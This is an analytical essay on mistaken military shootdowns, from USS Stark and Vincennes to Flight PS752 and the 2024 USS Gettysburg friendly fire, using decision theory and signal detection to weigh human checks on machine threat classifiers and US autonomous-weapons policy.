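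A member of the watch suggested a radio warning several minutes before the attack, and the officer in charge told him to wait. The crew radioed the jet only at about the time the pilot launched the first missile. They launched no decoys, left the close-range gun out of its automatic mode and did not turn the ship to give its weapons a clear view. The pilot fired from a little over 20 nautical miles away, a distance a missile covers in about two minutes at nearly the speed of sound, so the crew could have taken some of these steps even after the launch.

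The crew gained nothing by waiting, because these steps had almost no downside. In the earlier example, launching a decoy was worthwhile if the probability of attack was above 0.017. An officer who thought that one such approach in fifty was an attack should therefore have launched a decoy, and a radio call was justified at an even lower probability. Shooting down the jet would have required much more evidence, since so many Iraqi pilots had flown past American ships without harming them.

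Two Exocet missiles hit the frigate, killing 37 crew members and injuring 21. The Navy reprimanded the captain, Glenn Brindel, and the officer in charge of the watch, and both left the service. They may have settled too early on the belief that the jet was harmless, the kind of early closure that leads to a missed threat. But inattention would explain the same behaviour, and Sharp's investigation found plenty of it. Iraq apologised, and Saddam Hussein said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker. If so, the pilot had also skipped a check, and he had less excuse because nothing was threatening him.

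### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of a nuclear missile from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the control bunker south of Moscow. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but Petrov had only a few minutes, because the Soviet leaders would need the rest to decide whether to retaliate.

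The computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with the United States were also very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. But Petrov did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He did not fully trust the new satellite system, and the operators who watched its images could see no launch.

The five reported launches came from the same system and could share the same fault, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The base rate also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, the odds after an alarm would be 100 to 1 against an attack. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the odds were about even, which seems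 high on these figures.

Ground radar could still check the alarm, but only after the missiles had risen above its horizon. If the attack was real, waiting for radar would have given the leaders several minutes less warning. Even so, five warheads could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had many missiles in silos and submarines. A mistaken report of an attack could have led to a nuclear war. At even odds, the firing threshold implies treating the alarm as false if a mistaken report of an attack is worse than a late warning of a real one.

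Petrov reported a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Like the crew that fires at even odds, he committed to a course while still unsure whether the attack was real, though he chose to hold back. He said he knew he had been right only after more than 20 minutes had passed without an explosion.

This account depends heavily on what Petrov said years later, when he knew how the night had ended and may have remembered his doubts about the system as stronger than they were. He also could not launch anything himself. The officers and politicians above him might have waited for the radar even if he had reported an attack, so it is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war. But waiting was the right choice even if the risk of war was small.

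### USS Vincennes, 1988

The captain and crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes knew what had happened to Stark. On 3 July 1988 they were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport in Iran. The ship fired on it about seven minutes later. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the Navy's investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calculated that Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

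The crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had briefly received an identification code that Iranian military aircraft used. It probably came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment trained on the airport instead of following the contact. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, but many of them went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. The rest went out on the civil distress frequency, and the pilots might not have recognised that these were meant for them.

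In the last minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacking plane might. The ship's own recordings show that it was climbing steadily. Anyone could have discovered this by reading the altitude twice, a few seconds apart. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left late. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat.

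Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles and had already waited until the aircraft was about ten away. At around 380 knots, it was coming about a kilometre closer every five seconds. An F-14 is mainly used against other aircraft and would have had to come much nearer to bomb the ship. The crew would therefore have lost little protection by checking the altitude again, and a climb would have been strong evidence against an attack.

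The two missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of data had contributed to the mistake. On this account, once the operators believed the aircraft was an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that belief, which the investigation called "scenario fulfillment". This resembles freezing, and the evidence for it is unusually good because investigators could compare what the displays showed with what the crew reported.

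Later analysts offered another explanation for part of it. The combat system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that other aircraft. This could explain a report of a descent even if no one distorted the data, but it is hard to tell how many of the crew's reports came from this mix-up.

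Crowe judged that Rogers acted reasonably on the information he received. That can be true even if the crew as a whole failed, since a captain who hears that an F-14 is diving towards the ship has good reason to fire. But the crew had time to check the report against an instrument that could have corrected it, so the check was feasible under the standard in Article 57.

### Flight PS752, 2020

Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner, left Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence crews were on alert for an American response. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator of a missile battery near the airport mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

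Hajizadeh also said that the operator detected the aircraft 19 km away. A cruise missile flying at 250 m/s needs about 76 seconds to cover that distance, so the operator must have had more than ten seconds in total. According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in March 2021, about 45 seconds passed between his attempt to report the contact and the first launch. He may have had only ten seconds left after concluding that it was a threat, but in that case most of the time had already passed, and he could have used it for checks.

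The Iranian report attributes the shootdown to a chain of errors. The crew had moved the battery without realigning it, so the directions it displayed were wrong by 105 degrees. An airliner leaving the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from elsewhere. The operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without an answer, although the battery's procedures did not permit an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre.

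The alignment error affected only the aircraft's apparent direction. The aircraft was also climbing, as airliners do after take-off and low-flying cruise missiles generally do not, and other airliners had left Tehran that morning. The expected American response had raised the base rate of an attack, but the base rate of airliners near an international airport was much higher. Iran could have reduced the rate of airliners to almost zero by closing the airspace, and an unknown contact would then have been more likely to be a threat.

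Taking another look would probably have added little risk at first and more as the aircraft came closer. Whoever wrote the rule against firing without permission had already weighed that risk against the danger to airliners, and accepted that the battery would sometimes let a real missile through when communications failed. The operator replaced that decision with his own when he was least able to make it well.

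The battery fired a second missile about half a minute after the first, and all 176 people aboard died. In June 2021, a Canadian government team reported that it had found no evidence that the shooting was premeditated. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for a series of reckless decisions, including leaving the airspace open. It also criticised the Iranian report for concentrating on the operator and offering little evidence for its account.

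That criticism limits what we can conclude about the operator's state of mind. If the alignment error happened as Iran described, he had bad data. If he also ignored the climb and the failed call, he may have seized on an answer. But the investigators did not publish the display recordings or a full interview, which might have shown what he noticed.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two jets belonging to the aircraft carrier it was protecting, USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation almost a year later. The accompanying summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the error to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier's group of ships and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup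 means that people speak up when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the Navy's report. The cruiser detected two approaching contacts at 23:23 UTC on 21 December and announced at 23:24 that it was engaging the first. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the two launches between 23:25 and 23:26. On either account, the crew had about a minute or two to identify the first contact, far longer than a destroyer captain has against a ballistic missile.

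With full radar coverage, the cruiser might have had even more time. The first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, according to Shukla. A radar antenna 20 m above the sea can detect an aircraft at that height from about 120 km away, a distance the jet would need 13 minutes to cover. But The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that a radar plane overhead had a fault. A change of watch was also under way. The cruiser restored its coverage only shortly before it fired, according to TWZ.

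#### A silent identification system

Ships normally recognise friendly aircraft with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a coded query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The cruiser's IFF system had failed repeatedly. Shukla counts an average of eleven faults a day in the week before the incident, and five failures and resets in the last five hours that nobody reported up the chain of command. TWZ reports that the watch on duty did not know the system was not working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.

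The two jets therefore appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". According to Marine Corps Times, observers aboard also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. But Shukla lists two fighter patrols, some refuelling jets and the radar plane as still in the air.

This combination could have misled a crew that weighed its evidence perfectly. Suppose that six friendly aircraft still had to return, and that the crew expected half a missile on average in the same period. The base rate for an unknown contact would then be 0.5 / 6.5, or about 0.08. Suppose also that a working IFF system fails to get an answer from a friendly aircraft 5 percent of the time, and never gets a friendly answer from a missile. The effect of silence depends on what the crew believes about the system and about the traffic:

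| What the crew believes about its IFF | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief in a threat, starting from 0.08 | Belief in a threat, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 20 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| It is down 30 percent of the time | 3 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| It is down now | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With the earlier losses of 1 and 4, a crew that trusted its IFF and had no time for another look should have fired in either case. A crew that knew about the faults and expected returning aircraft would have been at or below the firing threshold. The numbers are invented, but they show that a hidden fault can make a crew highly confident and lead it to fire wrongly, even if it has no wish for closure.

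Other evidence suggested the aircraft was friendly. Most anti-ship cruise missiles fly faster than 300 knots and far below 2,000 feet, and the first jet was coming in to land. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the report's finding that "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly. Suppose a landing jet was ten times as likely as a missile to produce such a track. The track would then lower a 0.63 belief in a missile to about 0.14, below the threshold. But a crew that started at even odds and trusted its IFF would go only from 0.95 to 0.67, and would still be right to fire if it could not check further.

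#### Real missiles that night

The crew had good reason to expect missiles. The Houthis had tried to engage Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Marine Corps Times. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the strike group had just attacked Houthi positions for the first time, and that its ships and aircraft then spent several hours defending themselves against cruise missiles and attack drones. In Shukla's sequence, the radar plane reported three possible cruise missiles early in the evening and later tracked eight more threats.

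A high rate of attack earlier in the evening does not mean that the next contact was probably a missile. The last interceptions in Shukla's sequence came at 21:09, more than two hours before the cruiser fired at the jets. According to Business Insider, there was some confusion aboard about whether the attack had ended. The defensive fighters were returning, which added harmless contacts. The Houthi attack had also increased the number of friendly aircraft in the air, because the strike group kept some returning strike jets up to defend the ships.

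The captain, Justin Hodges, knew about that change. According to Marine Corps Times, he told investigators it had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. So he had at least one reason to ask which jets were still out. But the cruiser's crew had taken little part in planning the night's operations. Shukla says they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters.

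#### The checks left undone

Asking the carrier was probably the most useful check, since the first jet had already contacted the carrier's approach controllers. The crew could also have tested its own IFF, called the jets on the radio or compared their speed and height with those of a missile. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the report's finding that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shooting.

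In five more seconds, a jet at 300 knots would have come about 770 m closer, and a cruise missile at 300 m/s about 1.5 km closer. Shukla does not give the contact's range, so we can't tell whether the ship would have lost a shot by waiting. On the assumptions used earlier, a crew that believed it had detected a sea-skimming missile at the horizon would have had a little over 80 seconds before its last useful shot, and should have used some of that time to call the carrier.

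Shukla compares the incident with one in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile and fired in self-defence, killing both crew members. Shukla thinks a deliberate pause could have allowed the system to classify the aircraft correctly, because nobody expected such missiles in the area. The case for a pause on the cruiser is weaker, since the Houthis were firing cruise missiles, but it still seems strong enough given how many friendly aircraft had yet to land.

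#### The second missile

The first shot hit a jet whose crew had ejected moments before. The cruiser then fired at another jet following about five nautical miles behind. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) reports a 92-second gap between the shots, while Shukla describes a similar cycle after about 40 seconds. Even the shorter gap allows time for eight of the looks in the example.

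Evidence of a mistake was arriving by then. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us" (quoted in Marine Corps Times). TWZ says calls to cease fire went "ignored or unheard" on the cruiser. The crew can be faulted for closing their minds to these calls only if they heard them.

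The officers above them also had a chance to intervene. The strike group used "command by negation", which lets subordinate commanders act on their own unless a superior overrules them. Investigators found that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire "for almost five minutes" after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times. Task & Purpose reports that they also found the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

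Accounts of how the second missile missed also differ. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy’s investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. TWZ and Shukla report that the pilot accelerated or manoeuvred to escape it while its motor burned out, and that it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. If the missile simply missed, the miss is no evidence of what the cruiser's crew believed, but if they aborted it, they reversed their decision within seconds of firing, as a crew still revising its judgment would.

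The cruiser also targeted a third jet, but someone aboard yelled "abort" and the ship did not fire, WHRO reports. At least one person had therefore changed their mind about the threat or had never believed in it, and the others listened. This makes it unlikely that the whole crew had closed their minds to other explanations, although the shout could have stopped the shot without convincing everyone.

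#### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", but Task & Purpose, The Washington Times, Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* and Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* all have "reasonable". The difference matters because a responsible officer can still make an unreasonable decision, and reasonableness is the legal standard.

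In the finding quoted by TWZ, the investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, not just what he had in mind when he gave the order. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture. But they also held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the ship's equipment and the watch's proficiency, which implies that a captain must know whether the identification system he relies on works.

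This seems fair for the crew as a whole and somewhat hard on the captain at the moment of firing. If nobody had told him about the IFF faults that evening, he could not have allowed for them in the last minute. He could have asked, though, and the unreliable data link gave him a reason to. Breaking Defense reports that the investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. Other ships had the identification problem too. A Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent over 55 million dollars correcting faults in the combat system, according to TWZ.

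The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025. Marine Corps Times treats this as a removal, while The Washington Times notes that his two-year tour had ended and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him for cause.

#### Closure or bad data

The crew skipped a useful check that it apparently had time to make, so the first shot was premature. But broken IFF, a false belief that all the jets had landed and a night of real attacks would have led many careful people to the same conclusion.

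Conditions that can produce a strong need for closure were also present. WHRO reports that some of the watch had been on duty for more than nine hours, and Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the crew's grasp of events. But fatigue could also have led the crew to overlook the jets' speed and height without making them want an answer more than usual.

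The second shot is better evidence of closure, since the crew had more time and some contrary evidence existed, but it is still weak. Both jets appeared through the same faulty systems, so a crew that wrongly trusted its IFF would have made the same mistake twice. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would need to know who heard the cease-fire calls, when, and how confident they were before and after the first launch. This is hard to establish because the Navy has redacted much of the report.

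### A shootdown still under investigation

On 4 December 2026, another American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces, according to a preliminary military assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The F-16's pilot ejected and is in good condition. Nobody can judge whether the shot was reasonable until the full investigation now under way establishes how long the other crew had, what their sensors showed and which checks they could have made.

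## Human checks on a machine's threat classification

Software on a warship can label a contact as hostile before anyone on watch has formed an opinion, and an officer must then approve or refuse the engagement. The officer's review may add independent judgment, or it may only delay the decision. The machine's label is evidence, so we can assign it a likelihood ratio and work out when a further human check is worth the delay.

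### How much an alert proves

Suppose a classifier flags 95 percent of threats and 2 percent of harmless contacts. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5, so it is stronger evidence of a threat than two of the crew's threat-like looks but weaker than three.

When threats are rare, an alert from even an accurate classifier is far from proof of a threat. Consider a classifier that flags 95 percent of threats and 2 percent of harmless contacts. If 1 percent of contacts are threats, then out of every 10,000 contacts it flags 95 of the 100 threats and 198 of the 9,900 harmless contacts, so only about 32 percent of alerts are real. If 2 percent are threats, it flags 190 threats and 196 harmless contacts, and about 49 percent of alerts are real.

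In the missile example, 17 seconds after detection, a crew that has received the alert should fire at once rather than take an independent look if its belief in the threat is above 0.364. At a base rate of 1 percent, it should look, because the expected loss is 0.71 for looking and 0.79 for firing at once. At 2 percent it should fire, because the expected loss is 0.69 for firing and 0.97 for looking.

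This assumes that the look provides new information. Suppose instead that the officer examines the same radar track the classifier already used and always agrees with the alert. The crew fires anyway, but with one shot left instead of two. The expected loss rises to 1.06 at a base rate of 1 percent and 1.10 at 2 percent. Without a useful look, the threshold for firing is 0.216, so the crew should fire at once in both cases.

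| Base rate | Belief after the alert | Best action if the look is independent | Best action if the look repeats the machine's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 1% | 32% | Look again | Fire at once |
| 2% | 49% | Fire at once | Fire at once |

An officer who approves an alert within a second may be choosing well. But when firing at once is best, the approval protects nobody, because the ship fires at the same contacts it would have fired at with no officer present. A navy therefore shouldn't count such an approval as a safeguard.

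The absence of an alert is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.05. At a base rate of 1 percent, only about one unflagged contact in 2,000 is a threat. In the middle of an attack, when half of all contacts are threats, about 5 percent of unflagged contacts are threats. That is too low to justify firing but well above the 1.7 percent at which launching a decoy was worthwhile, so a crew that examines only the alerts will overlook contacts that warrant a decoy.

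### When a check is worth its seconds

The earlier comparison between the value of a look and the delay cost works for any check on an alert that the crew would otherwise fire on. Let h be the probability that the check confirms a real alert, and f the probability that it confirms a false one. At 17 seconds in the missile example,

value of the check = (1 − f) × (1 − p) − 2.8 × (1 − h) × p

The 2.8 is the extra loss from holding fire against a real missile instead of taking the one remaining shot. The loss from delay is still 0.84p.

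The navy has to measure h and f among contacts that the machine has flagged. An officer might recognise 80 percent of airliners in ordinary traffic but almost none of those that the classifier mistakes for threats, because whatever caused the software's error, such as a poor track, also misleads the officer. In that case f is close to 1, and the check prevents very few mistaken attacks.

At a base rate of 1 percent, an independent look by the officer is worth 0.36, and the loss from delay is 0.27. The look's value falls in proportion to how often it simply repeats the alert. If that happens more than about 24 percent of the time, the crew should fire at once.

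Signal detection theory gives a similar answer when the machine and the officer each produce a graded score instead of a yes or no. Let d₁ and d₂ be their sensitivities and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. For bell curves of equal width, the best combination of the two scores has

combined d′ = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²))

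The classifier's d′ is about 3.7, and the officer's is about 1.7 for a single look. If their errors are independent, the combined d′ is about 4.1. If their errors have a correlation of about 0.45, the combined d′ is only 3.7, so the officer adds nothing. Two observers using the same radar could easily have errors this correlated.

People can share errors even when no machine is involved. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes such a case in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). During a long firefight in August 2009, radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos doesn't explain why the reports agreed. But if the snipers and gunners expected an approaching enemy because of the intercepts,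 the three reports together were weaker evidence than three independent observations.

If the alert arrives at 12 seconds instead of 17, the crew can look for five seconds without losing a shot, and an independent look is worth taking at all three base rates in the table. So a faster classifier can make the human check more useful, as long as the crew uses the saved seconds to check rather than to shoot earlier.

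Finally, the check must be able to change what the crew does. At 17 seconds, the crew would fire whatever the check showed if the base rate of threats were above about 3 percent, and would hold fire whatever it showed if the base rate were below about 1 in 530. An officer who expects to be punished for refusing an alert would similarly tend to fire whatever the display shows.

### An alarm and its monitor

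Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse an automatic alarm paired with a human monitor, as in a factory, an airliner's cockpit or a power plant's control room. The alarm compares incoming data with programmed expectations. When it sounds, the person examines the data, confirms or rejects the alarm and decides what to do. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of pilots' collision warnings, credits Sorkin and Woods with the detailed analysis of such teams, which Pollack and Madans first studied in 1964.

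In their model, the pair is two detectors in sequence, each with its own sensitivity and criterion. Suppose a ship fires only when the classifier and an independent human check agree. It engages 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent, of threats and 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent, of harmless contacts. Out of 10,000 contacts at a base rate of 1 percent, it fires on 76 threats and 40 harmless contacts, compared with 95 and 198 for the classifier alone. The human check prevents four fifths of the wrongful shots but lets another 19 threats through.

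The alarm's criterion also determines how many alerts the person has to check, so the best criterion for the alarm alone may be a poor one for the alarm and the person together. Suppose a designer worried about misses adjusts the classifier to flag 99 percent of threats. With the same sensitivity, it will also flag about 8.5 percent of harmless contacts. Alerts per 10,000 contacts rise from 293 to about 940, and only about one in ten is a real threat.

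If the crew has time to check 300 alerts and can't tell which to check first, it can check every alert under the old setting but only about a third of them under the new one. That third would include about 32 of the 99 threats flagged, so although the new setting flags four more threats than the old one, more than 60 would go unchecked.

In this calculation, the human monitor is equally reliable no matter how many alerts arrive or how little time there is. Experiments suggest that people's use of an aid depends on how uncertain they are and how much time they have.

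### How people use aids when time is short

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

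Participants changed their answer on 17.7 percent of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8 percent after a 10-second view. The higher rate after the shorter view is not necessarily a bias. With less time to look, people gave worse first answers, which disagreed with the system more often, and they had better reason to defer to it because their own evidence was weaker.

The aid raised average accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, but a participant who always accepted its verdict, even just to finish sooner, would have scored 92 percent. Participants lost more accuracy by overruling correct advice than they gained by catching errors.

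The system made only six errors, two at each viewing time. On those trials, the proportion of correct answers fell after the advice by 44 percent with 2 seconds of viewing, 45 percent with 5 seconds and 31 percent with 10 seconds. These falls did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that time pressure made people accept more errors. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same general pattern, but its effects were not statistically significant.

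By a rough estimate from the published figures, participants who first disagreed with the system changed their minds about half the time when it was right and about 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. A change of mind therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favor of the system being right. But the photographs had disappeared by the time participants reconsidered, so they couldn't look again. An officer who can still query the contact might do better.

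*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a small pathology experiment with 28 participants, also suggests that people rely more on AI advice under time pressure. A score for how far participants moved their estimates towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. Participants who were more confident in their own ability relied on the advice less.

Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on an automated aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants under greater pressure did not depend more on an aid that was right 85 percent of the time. The task was fairly easy, and people were more accurate without the aid, so they had little reason to rely on it. Earlier studies had used more reliable aids and much stronger time pressure. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes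 engineering models of monitoring, which assume that people check a source according to how valuable its information is and how much time and effort it takes to get. The experiments fit that idea reasonably well, though people clearly don't calculate the value very accurately.

#### Identifying aircraft

The experiments closest to a crew's decision began with Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answer after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias (relying too much on a machine) and algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice without good reason). People with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards aversion. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the best informed were less prone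 to it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. The experimenters then gave them a recommendation, attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Some recommendations were wrong, and some trials included none.

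The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, 6.5 percent of the time compared with 11.6 percent. (A summary table gives 14 and 23 percent, a similar ratio.) The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public's rate barely differed between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, perhaps because of their training.

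Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice trials without time pressure, they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. There were only two possible answers, so the public did little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from almost any source.

The advice was also much less reliable than in the face-matching study. The experimenters randomised whether each recommendation was right, so if the conditions were equally common, it was right only half the time and the best policy was to ignore it. Slowness to change an answer therefore looks well calibrated in this experiment but foolish in the face-matching study. A navy cannot determine from either study how much an officer should trust a particular classifier.

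Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. They state that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The investigators' evidence was narrower, showing that the crew reported a descent when the system's data showed a climb. Even so, the case shows that a human check can replace good machine data with something worse.

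#### When the advice arrives

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues showed some participants an AI's recommendation along with the problem, and others only after they had given their own answer. Under time pressure, those who saw it with the problem were significantly faster, generally without being less accurate. Asking for an independent answer first therefore takes time, and on a ship that delay may mean losing a chance to fire.

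In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues studied how to divide limited time among decisions. They found that people stuck less closely to an AI's suggestion when they had longer to think, and proposed giving them more time on cases where the AI was less confident. This proposal resembles the crew's best policy, which is to use its looks on alerts that a look could overturn, but the proposal fails when the AI is confident and wrong.

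Strickland and colleagues developed an evidence accumulation model of how advice may affect a decision as it is being made, using air traffic controllers' conflict warnings. They found that people mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer the aid advised against, whereas an ideal observer would give the recommended answer a head start. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* uses the model as a worked example.

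One advantage is that a person can't reach a decision on the machine's advice alone and has to take in something from the display. But evidence that the machine is wrong also builds up more slowly, much as it does for an officer who has frozen on an early opinion. An aid could therefore lead people to show some of the behaviour of premature closure even when they have no particular wish for an answer.

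### Human judgment before and during an engagement

US policy treats defence against fast attacks as a special case. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

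The directive waives that review for "operator-supervised" systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems must target equipment, not people. Supervision here means an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the weapon can fire without the operator's consent.

The waiver removes only the senior review. All these weapons must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and go through realistic testing. Their displays must give operators clear feedback on the system's state, which the crew of USS Gettysburg lacked when the ship's identification equipment was failing. Under the directive, reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging a target, so some risk of false alarms is acceptable.

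The Department of Defense's 2012 version already had a similar exception for local defence. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision extended it to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles. This is harder to justify because, although the attack may be just as fast, a missed threat would kill nobody aboard. If losing an uncrewed boat counts as 0.5 and shooting down a harmless aircraft as 1, firing a perfect interceptor is justified only when the probability of an attack is above 0.67, instead of 0.2, which largely removes the case for firing on weak evidence.

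President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering a further revision, the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* allows 90 days for the rewrite and requires a review every year after that. NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, gives the deadline as early September. The latest published version is still from January 2023.

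"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) explains that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Those circumstances include the time available. The article also notes that a weapon's category can depend on how a military uses it. Anduril's Altius drone could reportedly complete a mission alone, but it counts as semi-autonomous because its operators approve each attack.

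By that standard, the officer in the example makes an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous by approving each alert, even if the approval adds nothing to the machine's data. The ship still shoots down the same aircraft as it would without the officer's approval.

#### The case for more human control

Campaigners want binding limits on autonomous weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that the law of war assumes a person makes a distinct decision to attack, which is no longer true of some weapons. In one case from July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to its operators had been programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. The operators had selected a type of target and never saw the civilians.

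Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict. The ICRC's 2021 position would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit the types of target, places and duration of use for the rest, and require supervision that allows a person to intervene in time. A ship's defences against missiles could meet those restrictions in the open sea, but less easily beneath an airline route.

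In a ship's defence, unlike the drone case, the crew has the contact on its screens and may be able to abort. But in both cases, an officer who has two seconds and only the machine's own data can't exercise much judgment, and may still take the blame. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that AI targeting in general may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

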